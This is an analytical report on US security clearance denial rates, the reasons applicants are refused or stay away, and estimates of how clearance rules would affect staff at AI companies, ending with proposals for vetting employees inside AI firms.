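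The 1,810 figure looks like the less reliable of the two. The department told Bigley it had made 1,421 denials and revocations by 23 April 2021. If the year ended at 1,810, it made only 389 more in the remaining five months. At the earlier pace it would have reached about 2,500. *Security Clearance Rejection*, a guide on Veteran.com, quotes a DCSA spokesman's count for the following year that was also higher, at 2,716 between October 2021 and July 2022 (*Security Clearance Rejection*). The 0.22 percent is therefore best treated as a minimum.

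The slide implies a rate for contractors of 1.1 to 1.4 percent of all adjudications, depending on whether one uses the 1,900 or the 2,529. Leaving out cases that ended without a decision raises the upper figure to about 1.7 percent. DOHA's director, Perry Russell-Hunter, gave a similar figure in March 2026, when he told the same advisory committee that 98 percent of all clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. His statement appears in *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), issued by ISOO, the federal office that oversees the classification system. The minutes give no counts behind the 98 percent. Someone asked whether DCSA would start reporting rejection rates for contractor applicants, and DCSA had not answered when ISOO issued the minutes in June.

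| Who | Period | Denied or revoked | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven named agencies | Fiscal 2015 | Not published | Not published | 0.0–8.5% (denials only) |
| Ten unnamed agencies | Fiscal 2016 | Not published | Not published | 0.0–6.6% (denials only) |
| Ten unnamed agencies | Fiscal 2017 | Not published | Not published | 0.0–5.9% (denials only) |
| All of Defense | Fiscal 2016–19, yearly average | 5,657 | Not published | Perhaps 1% |
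| All of Defense | Fiscal 2020 | 3,793 | 1,025,005 mixed cases | 0.37% |
| All of Defense | Fiscal 2021 | 1,810 | 836,461 mixed cases | 0.22% |
| Defense contractors | Probably fiscal 2021 | 1,900 or 2,529 | 180,800 adjudications | 1.1–1.4% |
| All applications and reinvestigations, per DOHA's director | March 2026 | Not published | Not published | About 2% |

New applicants probably face somewhat lower odds of denial than the contractor rates suggest. If the counts on the slide follow the order of the chart's legend, only 982 of the 2,529 cases came from a first investigation. Another 1,153 began with an alert, an incident report or a request about someone already in the system, and the rest came from reinvestigations.

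### Money, crime, drugs and foreign ties

Financial problems are the most common reason for denial in nearly every dataset. The oldest detailed breakdown is in the October 2017 letter to Congress about contractor staff who had received an interim decision. It shows how many of 486 denials cited each guideline, and Jones gives the full list. ClearanceJobs' *Top Issues in 2017 for Security Clearance Denials* counts the guidelines at issue in the 2,054 cases that DOHA heard in the first eleven months of that year. The contractor slide lists the five most common reasons in 2021. Many cases involve more than one guideline, so each column totals more than 100 percent.

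| Guideline | 486 contractor denials, 2017 | 2,054 DOHA cases, 2017 | 2,529 contractor denials and revocations, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, financial considerations | 378 (78%) | 1,497 (73%) | 1,823 (72%) |
| E, personal conduct | 102 (21%) | 408 (20%) | 1,211 (48%) |
| J, criminal conduct | 63 (13%) | 132 (6%) | 1,309 (52%) |
| H, drug involvement | 66 (14%) | 170 (8%) | 624 (25%) |
| G, alcohol consumption | 21 (4%) | 97 (5%) | 608 (24%) |
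| B, foreign influence | 33 (7%) | 254 (12%) | Not in the top five |
| C, foreign preference | 23 (5%) | 91 (4%) | Not in the top five |

The percentages in the last column assume that DCSA counted reasons for the same 2,529 cases. Crime and alcohol are much more prominent in that column, probably because the slide includes people who already had clearances. An arrest for drunk driving counts under both categories, and often starts a review of someone with no financial problems.

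Other figures on people who already have clearances support this. The 2017 letter covers 114 suspensions, of which 39 involved crime and 6 involved money. *Security Clearance Rejection* reports that crime accounted for 2,768 of the 9,302 clearances the Defense Department revoked in 2013, and money for 1,495. An AI company can therefore expect problems with debt and tax when staff first apply, and with arrests, drugs and workplace conduct once they have a clearance.

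Drug cases have grown as a share of DOHA cases, from 8 percent in 2017. ClearanceJobs' *Uptick in Security Clearance Appeal Cases Involving Drug Use* counted 44 drug cases among the 115 published from January to March of what appears to be 2025, or 38 percent. Three months is a small sample, and ClearanceJobs later reported that drug cases were steady over 2024 and 2025 as a whole. It counted 627 DOHA cases for 2025, a quarter fewer than the year before. Financial issues again outnumbered all other issues combined. Most of the drug cases involved people who had failed to disclose their drug use or planned to continue it because their state allowed it.

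DCSA almost never denies or revokes a clearance solely because of a psychological condition. It told Military Times that it had done so 68 times since 2012, out of nearly 5.4 million adjudications (Center for Deployment Psychology, *By The Numbers*, 2024). About 1.8 percent of those adjudications involved a psychological condition. These figures suggest that an engineer is unlikely to lose a clearance just for seeing a therapist.

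None of these shares measures the risk for a person with a particular problem. Suppose 10,000 people apply, adjudicators refuse 150 of them, and 10 of the refusals are over foreign influence, which is about the proportion in the 2017 letter. If only 100 of the applicants have parents in China, and all 10 of those refusals fall on them, one in ten of that group has been refused over family, even though foreign influence accounts for only one in 15 refusals overall. The government publishes the number of refusals under Guideline B but not the number of applicants with relatives in high-risk countries, so the real refusal rate for those applicants could be much higher or lower than in this example.

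### How contested cases end

DOHA publishes individual decisions but no totals, so ClearanceJobs counts them each year. ClearanceJobs calls them appeals, but most are a judge's first decision after the person has answered a Statement of Reasons.

Applicants win a minority of these cases. In 2021 judges granted 127 clearances and refused 335, a success rate of 27 percent (ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022)). ClearanceJobs' *2023 State of the Security Clearance Industry* (2023) reported 198 granted and 728 refused, a success rate of 21 percent. In that tally, the Appeal Board reversed only six favourable decisions and sent eleven cases back. Applicants with money problems do a little worse than average. ClearanceJobs' *Almost Half of All Appeals at DOHA Involve Financial Issues* reported that judges upheld almost 82 percent of denials in financial cases,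 often because the applicant had still not dealt with the debts or tax returns.

These odds apply only to contested cases, and they are much worse than an ordinary applicant's. Some contested cases were weak ones pursued by people who had nothing to lose by trying, so a well-prepared engineer with one late tax return should have a better than 21 percent chance of success.

Some cases end before a hearing. Russell-Hunter told the advisory committee that DOHA's lawyers had reviewed 1,024 Statements of Reasons for contractor employees over the previous calendar year and rejected 90 of them, nearly one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate before they were sent. The remaining 934 statements outnumber the 627 decisions that ClearanceJobs counted for 2025. The two totals may not cover the same people, but the gap suggests that many cases end without a published decision, for instance because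 the person gives up or changes jobs.

The yearly number of cases is a poor guide to how strict the government has become, because the pandemic, backlogs and the number of judges all affect how many decisions come out in a year. DOHA heard 2,054 cases in most of 2017 but 462 in 2021. Financial denials stayed almost level between 2022 and 2023, at 624 and 602 (ClearanceJobs).

### The Energy Department's laboratories

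The Energy Department runs its own clearance hearings for staff at the national laboratories, who include many physicists, engineers and computer scientists. Among the groups with published figures, this workforce probably most resembles an AI company's, though the laboratories also employ guards, technicians and office staff. The department hears about 140 contested cases a year. Alcohol is the most common concern in these cases. Jones calculated that psychological conditions made up 29 of the 202 concerns in fiscal 2023.

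Jones attributes the contrast with Defense to different counting methods. Energy counts every concern raised at a hearing, including those the person later resolves, whereas the 2017 letter covers only guidelines cited in denials. A concern that people usually resolve will therefore look more common in the Energy figures than in the letter's.

This cannot be the whole explanation. ClearanceJobs' count for 2017 also covers concerns in both granted and denied cases. Of its 2,054 cases, one involved a psychological concern and nearly three-quarters involved money. The two workforces, or the way the two departments investigate them, must therefore differ. Laboratory staff may have fewer unpaid debts because many have steady, well-paid jobs. If so, AI company staff may also have fewer debt cases than the Defense totals suggest, and proportionally more cases about alcohol or health.

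The Department of Energy's figures are small, and a single year can mislead. The hearings office explained in the department's *Fiscal Year 2021 Annual Report* that its judges had cleared the backlog from the first year of the pandemic within a few months, so the fiscal 2021 total included older cases.

### People who leave before a decision

Many applications end without an approval or a refusal. On DCSA's contractor slide, about 31,500 of the 180,800 adjudications did not end in a favourable decision, and at most 2,529 of those were denials or revocations. That leaves about 29,000 that ended some other way.

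Some of the 29,000 were harmless, since "no action" presumably covers alerts and requests that turned out not to need a decision. "Loss of jurisdiction" matters more for AI companies. It normally means the person no longer has the job or sponsor that justified the clearance, so the adjudicator has no case left to decide. An engineer who receives a worrying letter from DCSA and moves back to commercial work would be missing from the denial statistics, and so would one who left for a better salary. The slide does not give the reasons for loss of jurisdiction.

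DCSA offers conditional eligibility under only five guidelines: sexual behaviour, money, alcohol, drugs and crime. Foreign influence is not on the list, so an applicant with parents in China would not get this offer. An employee who does get it must return the response within 20 days, or the case closes with no determination, as Jones explains.

DCSA rejected 24,999 applications in fiscal 2021 for administrative faults such as missing fingerprints. These rejections are not denials either, and applicants can correct and resubmit the forms (*Security Clearance Rejection*). People looking for a denial rate sometimes mistake this figure for the number of denials, but it is about ten times larger.

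Long waits also remove people without a denial being recorded. Slides for the March 2026 meeting show that the fastest 90 percent of first-time Top Secret cases for contractors took about 240 to 290 days in recent quarters. An AI researcher with several job offers may not wait nine months for a role that depends on a clearance, and an employer may give the work to someone who already has one.

Foreign ties seem to affect waiting times more than denials. In each of its annual reports from 2015 to 2017, ODNI named foreign influence as the most common single reason for cases that took more than a year. At the National Security Agency in fiscal 2015, it was the sole adjudicative issue in 67 delayed cases, compared with 20 for money. ODNI wrote that agencies had trouble clearing people with rare skills, such as languages, because they often had many foreign associations. AI researchers who studied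 or worked abroad are in a similar position. A researcher with family in Shanghai may be more likely to give up after a year than to be denied, and only a denial would appear in the figures.

Denial figures also leave out applicants rejected during suitability screening, as happens at the FBI. Contractors can have a similar effect by choosing which employees to nominate. A company that privately asks staff about drug use and foreign relatives, and nominates only those with simple cases, will have a very low denial rate.

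### Errors in the official data

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the data that ODNI uses to oversee clearances. For GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), auditors recalculated 305 statistics from the third quarter of fiscal 2024, using the agencies' records of individual cases. They found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, together 63 percent of the total. Most of the inaccurate statistics were off by half or more.

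The errors affect the counts used to calculate a denial rate. ODNI requires agencies to report how many adjudications they complete, whether the result is approval, denial or revocation. Jones reports that GAO found this number inaccurate or incomplete at six of the seven agencies it examined. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret adjudications for contractors in the quarter, but its case records contained 142. For the same number of denials, a denial rate based on the reported figure would be about a sixth of the rate based on the records.

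GAO did not choose the seven agencies as a representative sample, so the 63 percent is not an error rate for all clearance data. But the seven report on more than 90 percent of clearance holders and include DCSA. GAO's method could also miss errors, because it counted a total as accurate if it matched the agency's own case records, even if those records were wrong. GAO recommended that ODNI set up a process for checking the reliability of the data, and ODNI neither agreed nor disagreed.

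The audit makes the conflict over fiscal 2021 less surprising, because two offices within DCSA could plausibly have produced different totals for that year without anybody comparing them. It covers 2024, however, so it does not prove that the older denial figures are wrong.

DCSA also checks the quality of decisions. In fiscal 2020 its reviewers examined 1 percent of national security cases and were satisfied with 97.3 percent of them. The remaining 2.7 percent is larger than any estimate of the Defense denial rate. Most of the faults in those cases may not have affected the outcome, but even a few wrong decisions could noticeably change a rate this low.

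### No figures by occupation

None of these datasets is broken down by occupation, employer, education or salary. They distinguish contractors from soldiers and civil servants, and sometimes Secret from Top Secret, but a software engineer at an AI company is in the same category as a shipyard welder.

The published DOHA decisions could partly fill the gap, because judges usually describe the applicant's job, age and education. A researcher could sort several years of decisions by occupation and see whether engineers face concerns about foreign ties or drugs more often than other contractors do. This could show which problems bring technology staff before a judge, but not how many of them the government refuses. DCSA could calculate the refusal rate for technology staff because it holds the application forms, which list each person's employment.

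## People who never apply

Official denial figures cover only people who applied. Others never apply because they expect the government to turn them down or don't want the job on its terms. A guideline can therefore keep someone out of classified work even if no adjudicator would have denied them a clearance under it.

Some people are right not to apply, such as a daily marijuana user who doesn't intend to stop and would fail under the Bond Amendment. The government loses out, however, when someone who ate one marijuana gummy at university doesn't apply because they think it rules them out for life. Better publicity about the rules might persuade that person to apply, but only a change in the law would make the daily user eligible.

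### Four ways of staying out

An AI company with a new classified contract can lose candidates for cleared work in four ways before an adjudicator reviews a case. A graduate sees that a job needs a clearance and doesn't apply. A new recruit reads the drug questions on the SF-86 and withdraws. An engineer already at the company asks to stay on commercial work. A manager passes over an employee whose partner comes from Beijing and nominates someone else. The first three are self-selection, but in the fourth the manager makes the decision, and the employee may never hear of it.

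Suppose 100 engineers at the company are suitable for the project. Thirty ask to stay on commercial work, four withdraw and managers pass over six, so the government receives 60 applications and refuses one. The denial rate is 1.7 percent, although 41 of the 100 engineers have no clearance. It is hard to work out how many of the 40 who never applied stayed out because of the guidelines, and how many because they dislike military work, secrecy or the pay.

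### The 2023 marijuana survey

The most direct evidence that a guideline deters people concerns marijuana. In February 2023, ClearanceJobs and the Intelligence and National Security Foundation, the charitable arm of the industry association INSA, surveyed 905 US citizens aged 18 to 30. All respondents had at least a high school diploma and lived or studied in California, Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Texas, Virginia or Washington, D.C. ClearanceJobs published the results that April in *(Uncleared) and Confused*.

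| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Had used marijuana in the past 12 months | 40% |
| Had decided not to apply for a cleared job because of the marijuana policy | 20% |
| Had withdrawn an application because of it | 10% |
| Would not apply if they had to report drug or alcohol use | 21% |
| Would not seek a cleared job because of the policy, after learning what it was | 25% |
| Would not stop using marijuana to improve their chances | 18% |
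| Would not abstain while holding a clearance | 15% |
| Knew the policy for both applicants and clearance holders | 4% |

Accounts of the survey differ on whether the rules would deter one young person in four or one in five, because ClearanceJobs asked two different questions. The 25 percent responded just after learning the marijuana policy. The 21 percent chose an item covering "marijuana or other drug or alcohol usage" from a list of clearance requirements, so some of them may have been thinking of alcohol. The 25 percent figure is therefore the better measure of the marijuana rules, although the sponsors' announcement, INSA's *New INSF and ClearanceJobs Paper* (2023), led with one in five.

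INSA also stated that 30 percent had avoided or withdrawn an application, which is the sum of the 20 percent and 10 percent who chose each answer. But respondents could choose both, and 71 percent chose neither, so the true share is about 29 percent.

The share who reported withdrawing an application, 10 percent, seems too high. The seven places probably have around 15 million citizens of that age, so 10 percent would be 1.5 million people, about two and a half times the government's approvals in fiscal 2017. Some respondents may have counted an online job application they abandoned, and people on commercial survey panels sometimes answer carelessly. The 20 percent figure for deciding not to apply could be inflated for the same reasons.

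ClearanceJobs reports a margin of error of 3.23 points, but this covers only chance variation in a random sample. Weighting the panel by age, race and gender cannot correct for other differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

Few respondents understood the rules. Federal News Network reported that 23 percent knew that marijuana use was one factor among several for applicants, and that nearly a quarter thought past use disqualified people automatically. Another 40 percent thought that clearance holders could use marijuana, either anywhere or in states where it was legal. People who think past use automatically disqualifies them may needlessly decide not to apply. Those who think clearance holders can use marijuana in states where it is legal may apply, get a clearance and then lose it, as the project manager in Illinois did.

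Explaining the policy may not bring most of these people back. After ClearanceJobs explained it, 25 percent of respondents were still put off, compared with the 29 percent who said they had already stayed away. The two groups may not be the same people, and the 25 percent probably includes some who would never have taken a cleared job anyway, since 13 percent had ruled one out at the start of the survey. The 15 percent who would not abstain while holding a clearance are the clearest cases of people excluded by the rule itself.

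Both sponsors have an interest in the result. ClearanceJobs sells recruiting services to employers of cleared staff, and INSA's industry would gain from a larger supply of applicants. This doesn't make the answers false, but it may explain why the announcement emphasised lost talent. The paper also wrongly states that the 2023 Intelligence Authorization Act prohibits clearance denials based on drug use before employment. Federal News Network reported that Republican senators' opposition had kept a similar marijuana provision out of the final bill.

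The survey is almost four years old, and the government has since moved some medical marijuana to Schedule III. The survey also left out Washington State, New York and Massachusetts, where many AI staff work. Among respondents who had a degree or were studying for one, 37 percent were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. ClearanceJobs wrote that demographic differences had little effect on most answers, except that LGBTQ respondents were more likely to be put off by having to report drug use. ClearanceJobs did not publish answers by field of study, but if field also had little effect, engineers are about as easily deterred as anyone else their age.

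Officials have worried about this for years. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that he had to compete for people to fight cybercrime, and that some of them wanted to smoke marijuana on the way to the interview. He later told senators that he had been trying to be both serious and funny. Avril Haines made the same point in March 2023, when she told a Senate committee that the intelligence agencies wanted "the talent that exists in America". Neither said how many recruits the agencies had lost.

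### What RAND's studies found

People misunderstand more than the marijuana rules. Company security officers told RAND researchers that some people think student debt or foreign travel automatically disqualifies them (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*). An earlier RAND study found the same belief in social media posts.

People often find it hard to check such beliefs on official websites. Walsh and colleagues searched the sites of 16 federal agencies as a first-time applicant might, looking for seven topics such as the steps in the process and the whole-person concept. They found all seven on one site and none on three others. Only three sites explained any of the guidelines in detail. They also searched six contractors' sites, two of which had nothing on the subject. Agencies and companies may give better material to people who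 are already applying, but that doesn't help people who are still deciding.

People who are unsure of the criteria get advice from friends, online forums and AI chatbots. RAND researchers found that chatbots sometimes gave useful answers about vetting, but their reliability varied with context. AI company staff are probably among the most likely to ask a chatbot. Someone who wants to know whether past LSD use matters would do better to read Guideline H, the short guideline on drug use.

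People may also decide not to apply because they expect the government to treat them badly. Walsh and colleagues report that applicants may fear that admitting past drug use could lead to prosecution or get back to their employer. In an earlier RAND study, some dual and naturalised citizens said interviewers had made them feel not "American enough". A Chinese American researcher who hears this from a former colleague may not apply, even if all their relatives live in California and Guideline B would cause them no trouble.

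*Updating Personnel Vetting and Security Clearance Guidelines for Future Generations* (Posard, Ellinger and colleagues, 2021) examines which guidelines fit younger adults badly by comparing the 80 disqualifying conditions in SEAD 4 with trends that vary by age. It concludes that marijuana has become less of a concern, while non-medical use of prescription drugs is a growing one. It also cites student debt, alternative financial instruments, more contact with foreign nationals and conduct online. Most of these are common among AI staff too, many of whom studied with people from abroad and hold shares or tokens.

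Posard and colleagues also noted that older government criteria treated living with an unmarried partner and homosexual conduct as risks. ODNI's current guidelines list neither. Someone who learned about clearances from a parent who held one in the 1970s could easily be put off by a rule that no longer exists.

RAND's work describes confusion much better than it measures the effects of that confusion. For the June report, Walsh and colleagues held four interviews with government vetting experts at two agencies and attended three online sessions with company security officers. They did not interview applicants, but they drew on older RAND studies that did. The government office coordinating vetting reform paid for the work. The report's conclusion that confusing guidance can discourage qualified people is very plausible, but the report does not estimate how many.

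*Assessing misperceptions online about the security clearance process* (Posard, Beaghley and colleagues, 2023) examined the questions people ask on public forums and the answers they get. Anyone who posts a question is at least considering a clearance, so the study would not include a software engineer who saw "security clearance" in a job advertisement and closed the page.

### Technology workers and military projects

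Some AI staff would refuse classified work even if the government cleared everyone who asked. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a spring 2020 survey of AI professionals at American companies by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Of 160 respondents, 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

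Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Each considered one of five imaginary contracts. Of those offered an American disaster relief project, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent of those offered augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. Each group had only about 20 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

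Aiken and colleagues also asked people what they would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all five versions, 36 percent said they would express interest in joining the project and 20 percent said they would avoid it. At those rates, a company could staff a small classified team entirely with volunteers. Self-selection would then affect the views represented on the team more than the company's ability to fill it.

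Aiken and colleagues gave 76 respondents a list of possible downsides that included security clearance and classification requirements. People who felt positive about defence work chose this fairly often, but only one of the 17 who felt negative did (6 percent). The negative group was much more worried about how the military would use their work.

This suggests that clearance rules mainly put off people who would otherwise be interested, while moral objections keep the others away. But the option covered two different concerns, because someone who chose it might have feared questions about drugs or a parent in China, or might have disliked being unable to talk about their work. Limits on publishing were a separate option.

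The survey by Aiken and colleagues also had a low response rate, with replies from 4 percent of the roughly 4,000 people they emailed. Another limit is that 19 percent of the respondents who gave their citizenship were not Americans, so they could not have held an ordinary clearance whatever they thought of the Pentagon.

RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers on related questions between December 2020 and April 2021. *Data Safeguarding Plan* names two Pentagon offices as funders. According to CSET, which compared the two surveys, 71 percent of the engineers were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision, although most accepted a wide range of other military uses. RAND asked about comfort with military AI, which is quite different from willingness to work on it, and its response rate was only 1.1 percent.

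RAND found that almost 20 percent of the engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with fewer than 2 percent of those in Silicon Valley (ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). Military service is a common way to get a first clearance and to learn how the process works. An engineer at an AI company is therefore less likely than one at a defence contractor to have a colleague who can explain that one old arrest probably won't disqualify them.

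The disputes of 2026 provide more recent evidence, but only about people who felt strongly enough to act. In April more than 600 Google employees, many of them at its AI laboratory DeepMind, signed a letter asking the chief executive to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon (News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). They argued that classification would stop Google from knowing how the military used its models. Google signed a classified agreement hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

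*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported the departure of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. Another researcher, Turner, described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* opposing the deal from inside the company before leaving. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement, citing surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left the same month to join Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* linked both OpenAI departures to values, but Schwarzer also said he wanted to return to doing research himself.

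The signatories were well under 1 percent of Google's workforce, and most people who dislike military work presumably stay on other projects. But these objections were to surveillance, weapons and weak oversight, and revising SEAD 4 would not address them. The Google employees complained about secrecy, but any colleagues who find out how the military uses the models will have agreed to hold a clearance, and so will tend to be more comfortable with the work than those who signed the letter.

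### Pay, waiting and secrecy

Low pay deters even people who would meet the guidelines. In a 2026 ClearanceJobs survey of recruiters, 43 percent said the main reason cleared candidates turned down offers was higher pay elsewhere, and 34 percent said it was another offer the candidates already had. These candidates already held clearances, so worry about the criteria can't explain why they declined. The average maximum signing bonus was $10,158, which is very little compared with the pay at leading AI companies.

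Pay probably matters less to someone who already works at an AI company, because an engineer who moves from a commercial team to a classified one may keep the same salary and shares. An outsider who chooses an intelligence agency over an AI company might give up most of their potential income, and would probably face that pay cut with or without a marijuana rule.

Waiting also affects applicants unevenly. A first Top Secret case can take nine months or so, during which current employees can carry on with commercial work, but an applicant from outside may have no income from the new job. Stebbins, Girven and Ryan (2023), in *National Security Employment*, expected private employers to keep their advantages in speed and flexibility of location for the foreseeable future. Location is a particular problem for classified work, which people generally have to do in approved buildings.

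Secrecy is a drawback for researchers whose reputation depends on publishing. In CSET's survey, several AI professionals said the best reason to avoid defence projects was restrictions on their research, such as being unable to publish results. A person with no drug use, debts or foreign relatives could still choose not to seek a clearance for this reason.

The existing surveys can't rank these reasons because each offered respondents a different list. ClearanceJobs asked young people which clearance requirements would put them off, without offering pay or moral objections as choices. CSET asked about many aspects of defence work but covered the whole clearance process in one item. Unsurprisingly, drug use ranks near the top in the ClearanceJobs survey, and the ethics of war ranks at the top in CSET's.

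A better survey would offer the same engineers several versions of a job, changing one feature at a time, such as pay, waiting time, freedom to publish, the project's purpose or whether past marijuana use counted against them. If removing the marijuana rule changed few answers but changing the purpose changed many, the government would gain few applicants from relaxing Guideline H. Until then, the most reasonable guess is that moral objections and secrecy deter more staff at AI companies than the guidelines do. The guidelines probably matter most to people with a specific worry, such as recent drug use or parents in China.

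### When the employer chooses

Companies decide which employees to put forward for a clearance, and a cautious manager has good reasons to choose people whose backgrounds are simple to investigate. A long investigation can delay a contract, and a denied clearance leaves a gap in the team.

Under the contractor security rules, a company's security office may review an employee's SF-86 only for completeness and may not use the answers for any other purpose within the company. But managers can make assumptions before anyone fills in a form. They might pass over a colleague with a Chinese surname whose whole family lives in Ohio, and nominate one whose French wife has a brother who works for a French ministry. Passing over Chinese Americans as a group would probably violate federal employment discrimination law.

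Preferring people who already have clearances is a more respectable way to get a similar result. OpenAI does this for its personnel security post, where experience with classified programmes is relevant. An AI company that did it for engineers would draw heavily on veterans and former defence contractors, and much less on the researchers who build its commercial models.

Employees with weak cases have a reason to go along with this. The SF-86 asks whether the government has ever denied the applicant a clearance, so they would have to report a refusal on every later application, whereas never applying leaves no record. A researcher who stopped using marijuana three months ago might sensibly ask to join the classified project next year instead. The company would lose them only temporarily, as long as someone remembered to ask them again.

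## Applying the criteria to a whole AI company

If the government made every US citizen at an AI company go through the clearance process, the company would probably lose a much larger share of its staff than published denial rates imply, because those rates leave out people who never applied. At the 1 to 2 percent rate published for Defense Department contractors, a company of 1,000 would lose only ten to twenty people.

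### Why volunteers have a low denial rate

The size of the error depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of staff with a disqualifying fact, such as recent drug use or parents in a hostile country. Let s be the share of those people who do not apply when applying is voluntary. Let q be the chance that an adjudicator denies clearance to someone with such a fact.

If p = 0.2, s = 0.9 and q = 0.5, then 200 of 1,000 staff have a disqualifying fact, and 180 of them don't apply. The other 20 apply along with the 800 staff who have no disqualifying fact, and adjudicators refuse 10. The denial rate is 10 out of 820, or about 1.2 percent. If everyone must apply, adjudicators refuse 100 of the 1,000, or 10 percent, although neither the staff nor the guidelines have changed.

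The failure rate among volunteers is p(1 − s)q / (1 − ps), and the rate for a compulsory screen is pq. In the first formula, the numerator is the share of people who have the fact, apply anyway and fail, and the denominator is the share who apply.

A published rate cannot reveal the compulsory one unless somebody also knows s. With q fixed at 0.5, four very different workforces produce the same 1.2 percent:

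| Affected people who stay away (s) | Staff with a disqualifying fact (p) | Denial rate among volunteers | Denial rate if everyone must apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 20% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 95% | 33% | 1.2% | 17% |

Many people without a disqualifying fact don't apply because they dislike military work or secrecy. The formula counts them as applicants, so it understates the refusal rate among people who do apply. If half of the 800 unaffected staff in the example stayed out, adjudicators would refuse 10 of 420 applicants, or 2.4 percent. The formula also uses the same q for people who apply and people who don't. Daily marijuana users who stay away would face a higher q, and people who wrongly think a single marijuana gummy years ago rules them out would face a lower one.

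### An estimate for 1,000 US citizens

A rough estimate for a real company has to use data from other groups. In the 2023 ClearanceJobs survey, 15 percent of young Americans said they would not abstain from marijuana while holding a clearance. If the same share of 1,000 staff refused, 150 would drop out. Among the remaining 850, the contractor denial rate of 1.4 percent would remove about 12 more, and the CIA's rate of 8.5 percent would remove about 72. The company would lose about 162 to 222 people in total.

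None of these inputs comes from data specific to AI staff. The 15 percent comes from young people in any line of work answering a hypothetical question. The 1.4 percent covers all kinds of decisions about Defense contractors, many of whom already had clearances. The 8.5 percent is from fiscal 2015 and covers people who wanted to work in intelligence.

| Staff who refuse to abstain | Drop out | Refused at 1.4% | Refused at 8.5% | Total lost |
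|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 13 | 81 | 63–131 |
| 15% | 150 | 12 | 72 | 162–222 |
| 25% | 250 | 11 | 64 | 261–314 |

The total depends most on the marijuana figure. Raising that figure from 5 to 25 percent adds nearly 200 people, while moving from the lowest denial rate to the highest adds only 50 to 70.

The survey's figure of 15 percent who would refuse to stop using marijuana is probably too high for people who already work at an AI company. A survey respondent loses nothing by refusing, but an engineer with unvested shares has a strong reason to stop. Since 40 percent of respondents had used marijuana in the past year, 15 percent is equivalent to more than a third of the users.

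The denial rates have the opposite fault. They come from volunteers, so applying them to 850 people who had no choice repeats the mistake that the formula exposes. Losing the 150 removes only some of the people who would not have volunteered. Engineers who hid a tax problem or have parents in China remain. In an invented example, if 100 of the 850 had close family in China and adjudicators refused half of them, that alone would remove 50 people. An AI company probably employs more people with close family in China than a typical defence contractor does. Refusals would outnumber the 150 who drop out only if the compulsory denial rate were above about 18 percent, which is close to the rate in the last row of the first table.

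### Staff who are not citizens

This sum excludes non-citizens, since they cannot hold an ordinary clearance. The leading AI companies do not publish how many of their staff are foreign nationals. The best current figure for researchers is from CSET, which found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. China was the most common place of origin, followed by India.

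That figure includes naturalised Americans and people born in the United States who studied elsewhere, so it is not a count of non-citizens. It also dates from about 2023, and many of the researchers worked at universities. The National Security Policy Center (2026) reports that international students earned nearly 60 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in the last decade. This is a closer measure of citizenship, though some of those graduates have since become citizens or left. According to Lawfare, about 70 percent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley, a much broader group, were born abroad.

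If half of CSET's 70 percent had become citizens, the other half, 350 of every 1,000 researchers, would be ineligible as noncitizens. The half is a guess, but 350 is larger than any total in the table. A company that required clearances for all its research would therefore probably lose more people to the citizenship rule than to the thirteen guidelines.

### Two plans for vetting inside the company

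The Commerce Department's June 2026 licence order for two Anthropic models involved no vetting of individuals. It also covered Anthropic's employees, "many of whom are foreign nationals", according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence for Claude Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

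*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July by the law and policy site Just Security, proposes that AI companies vet people according to the harm their access could do. The proposal is modelled on technology control plans, which chip makers and defence firms have used for decades to set out who may see what and under which conditions. They do this because US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

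For most staff, companies would check only immigration status and government lists of restricted people. They would review the foreign contacts of staff who query unreleased models or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the strictest checks. Companies would adapt SEAD 4 for this group, weighing factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, and would add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

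The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies' security staff, has a more demanding plan. Its name refers to Security Level 5, RAND's term for defences that might withstand the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts every position into one of five tiers, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. Employees in all five tiers fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form, and their answers are checked only against sources that a company can lawfully use. The top two tiers also require interviews with the employee and with referees.

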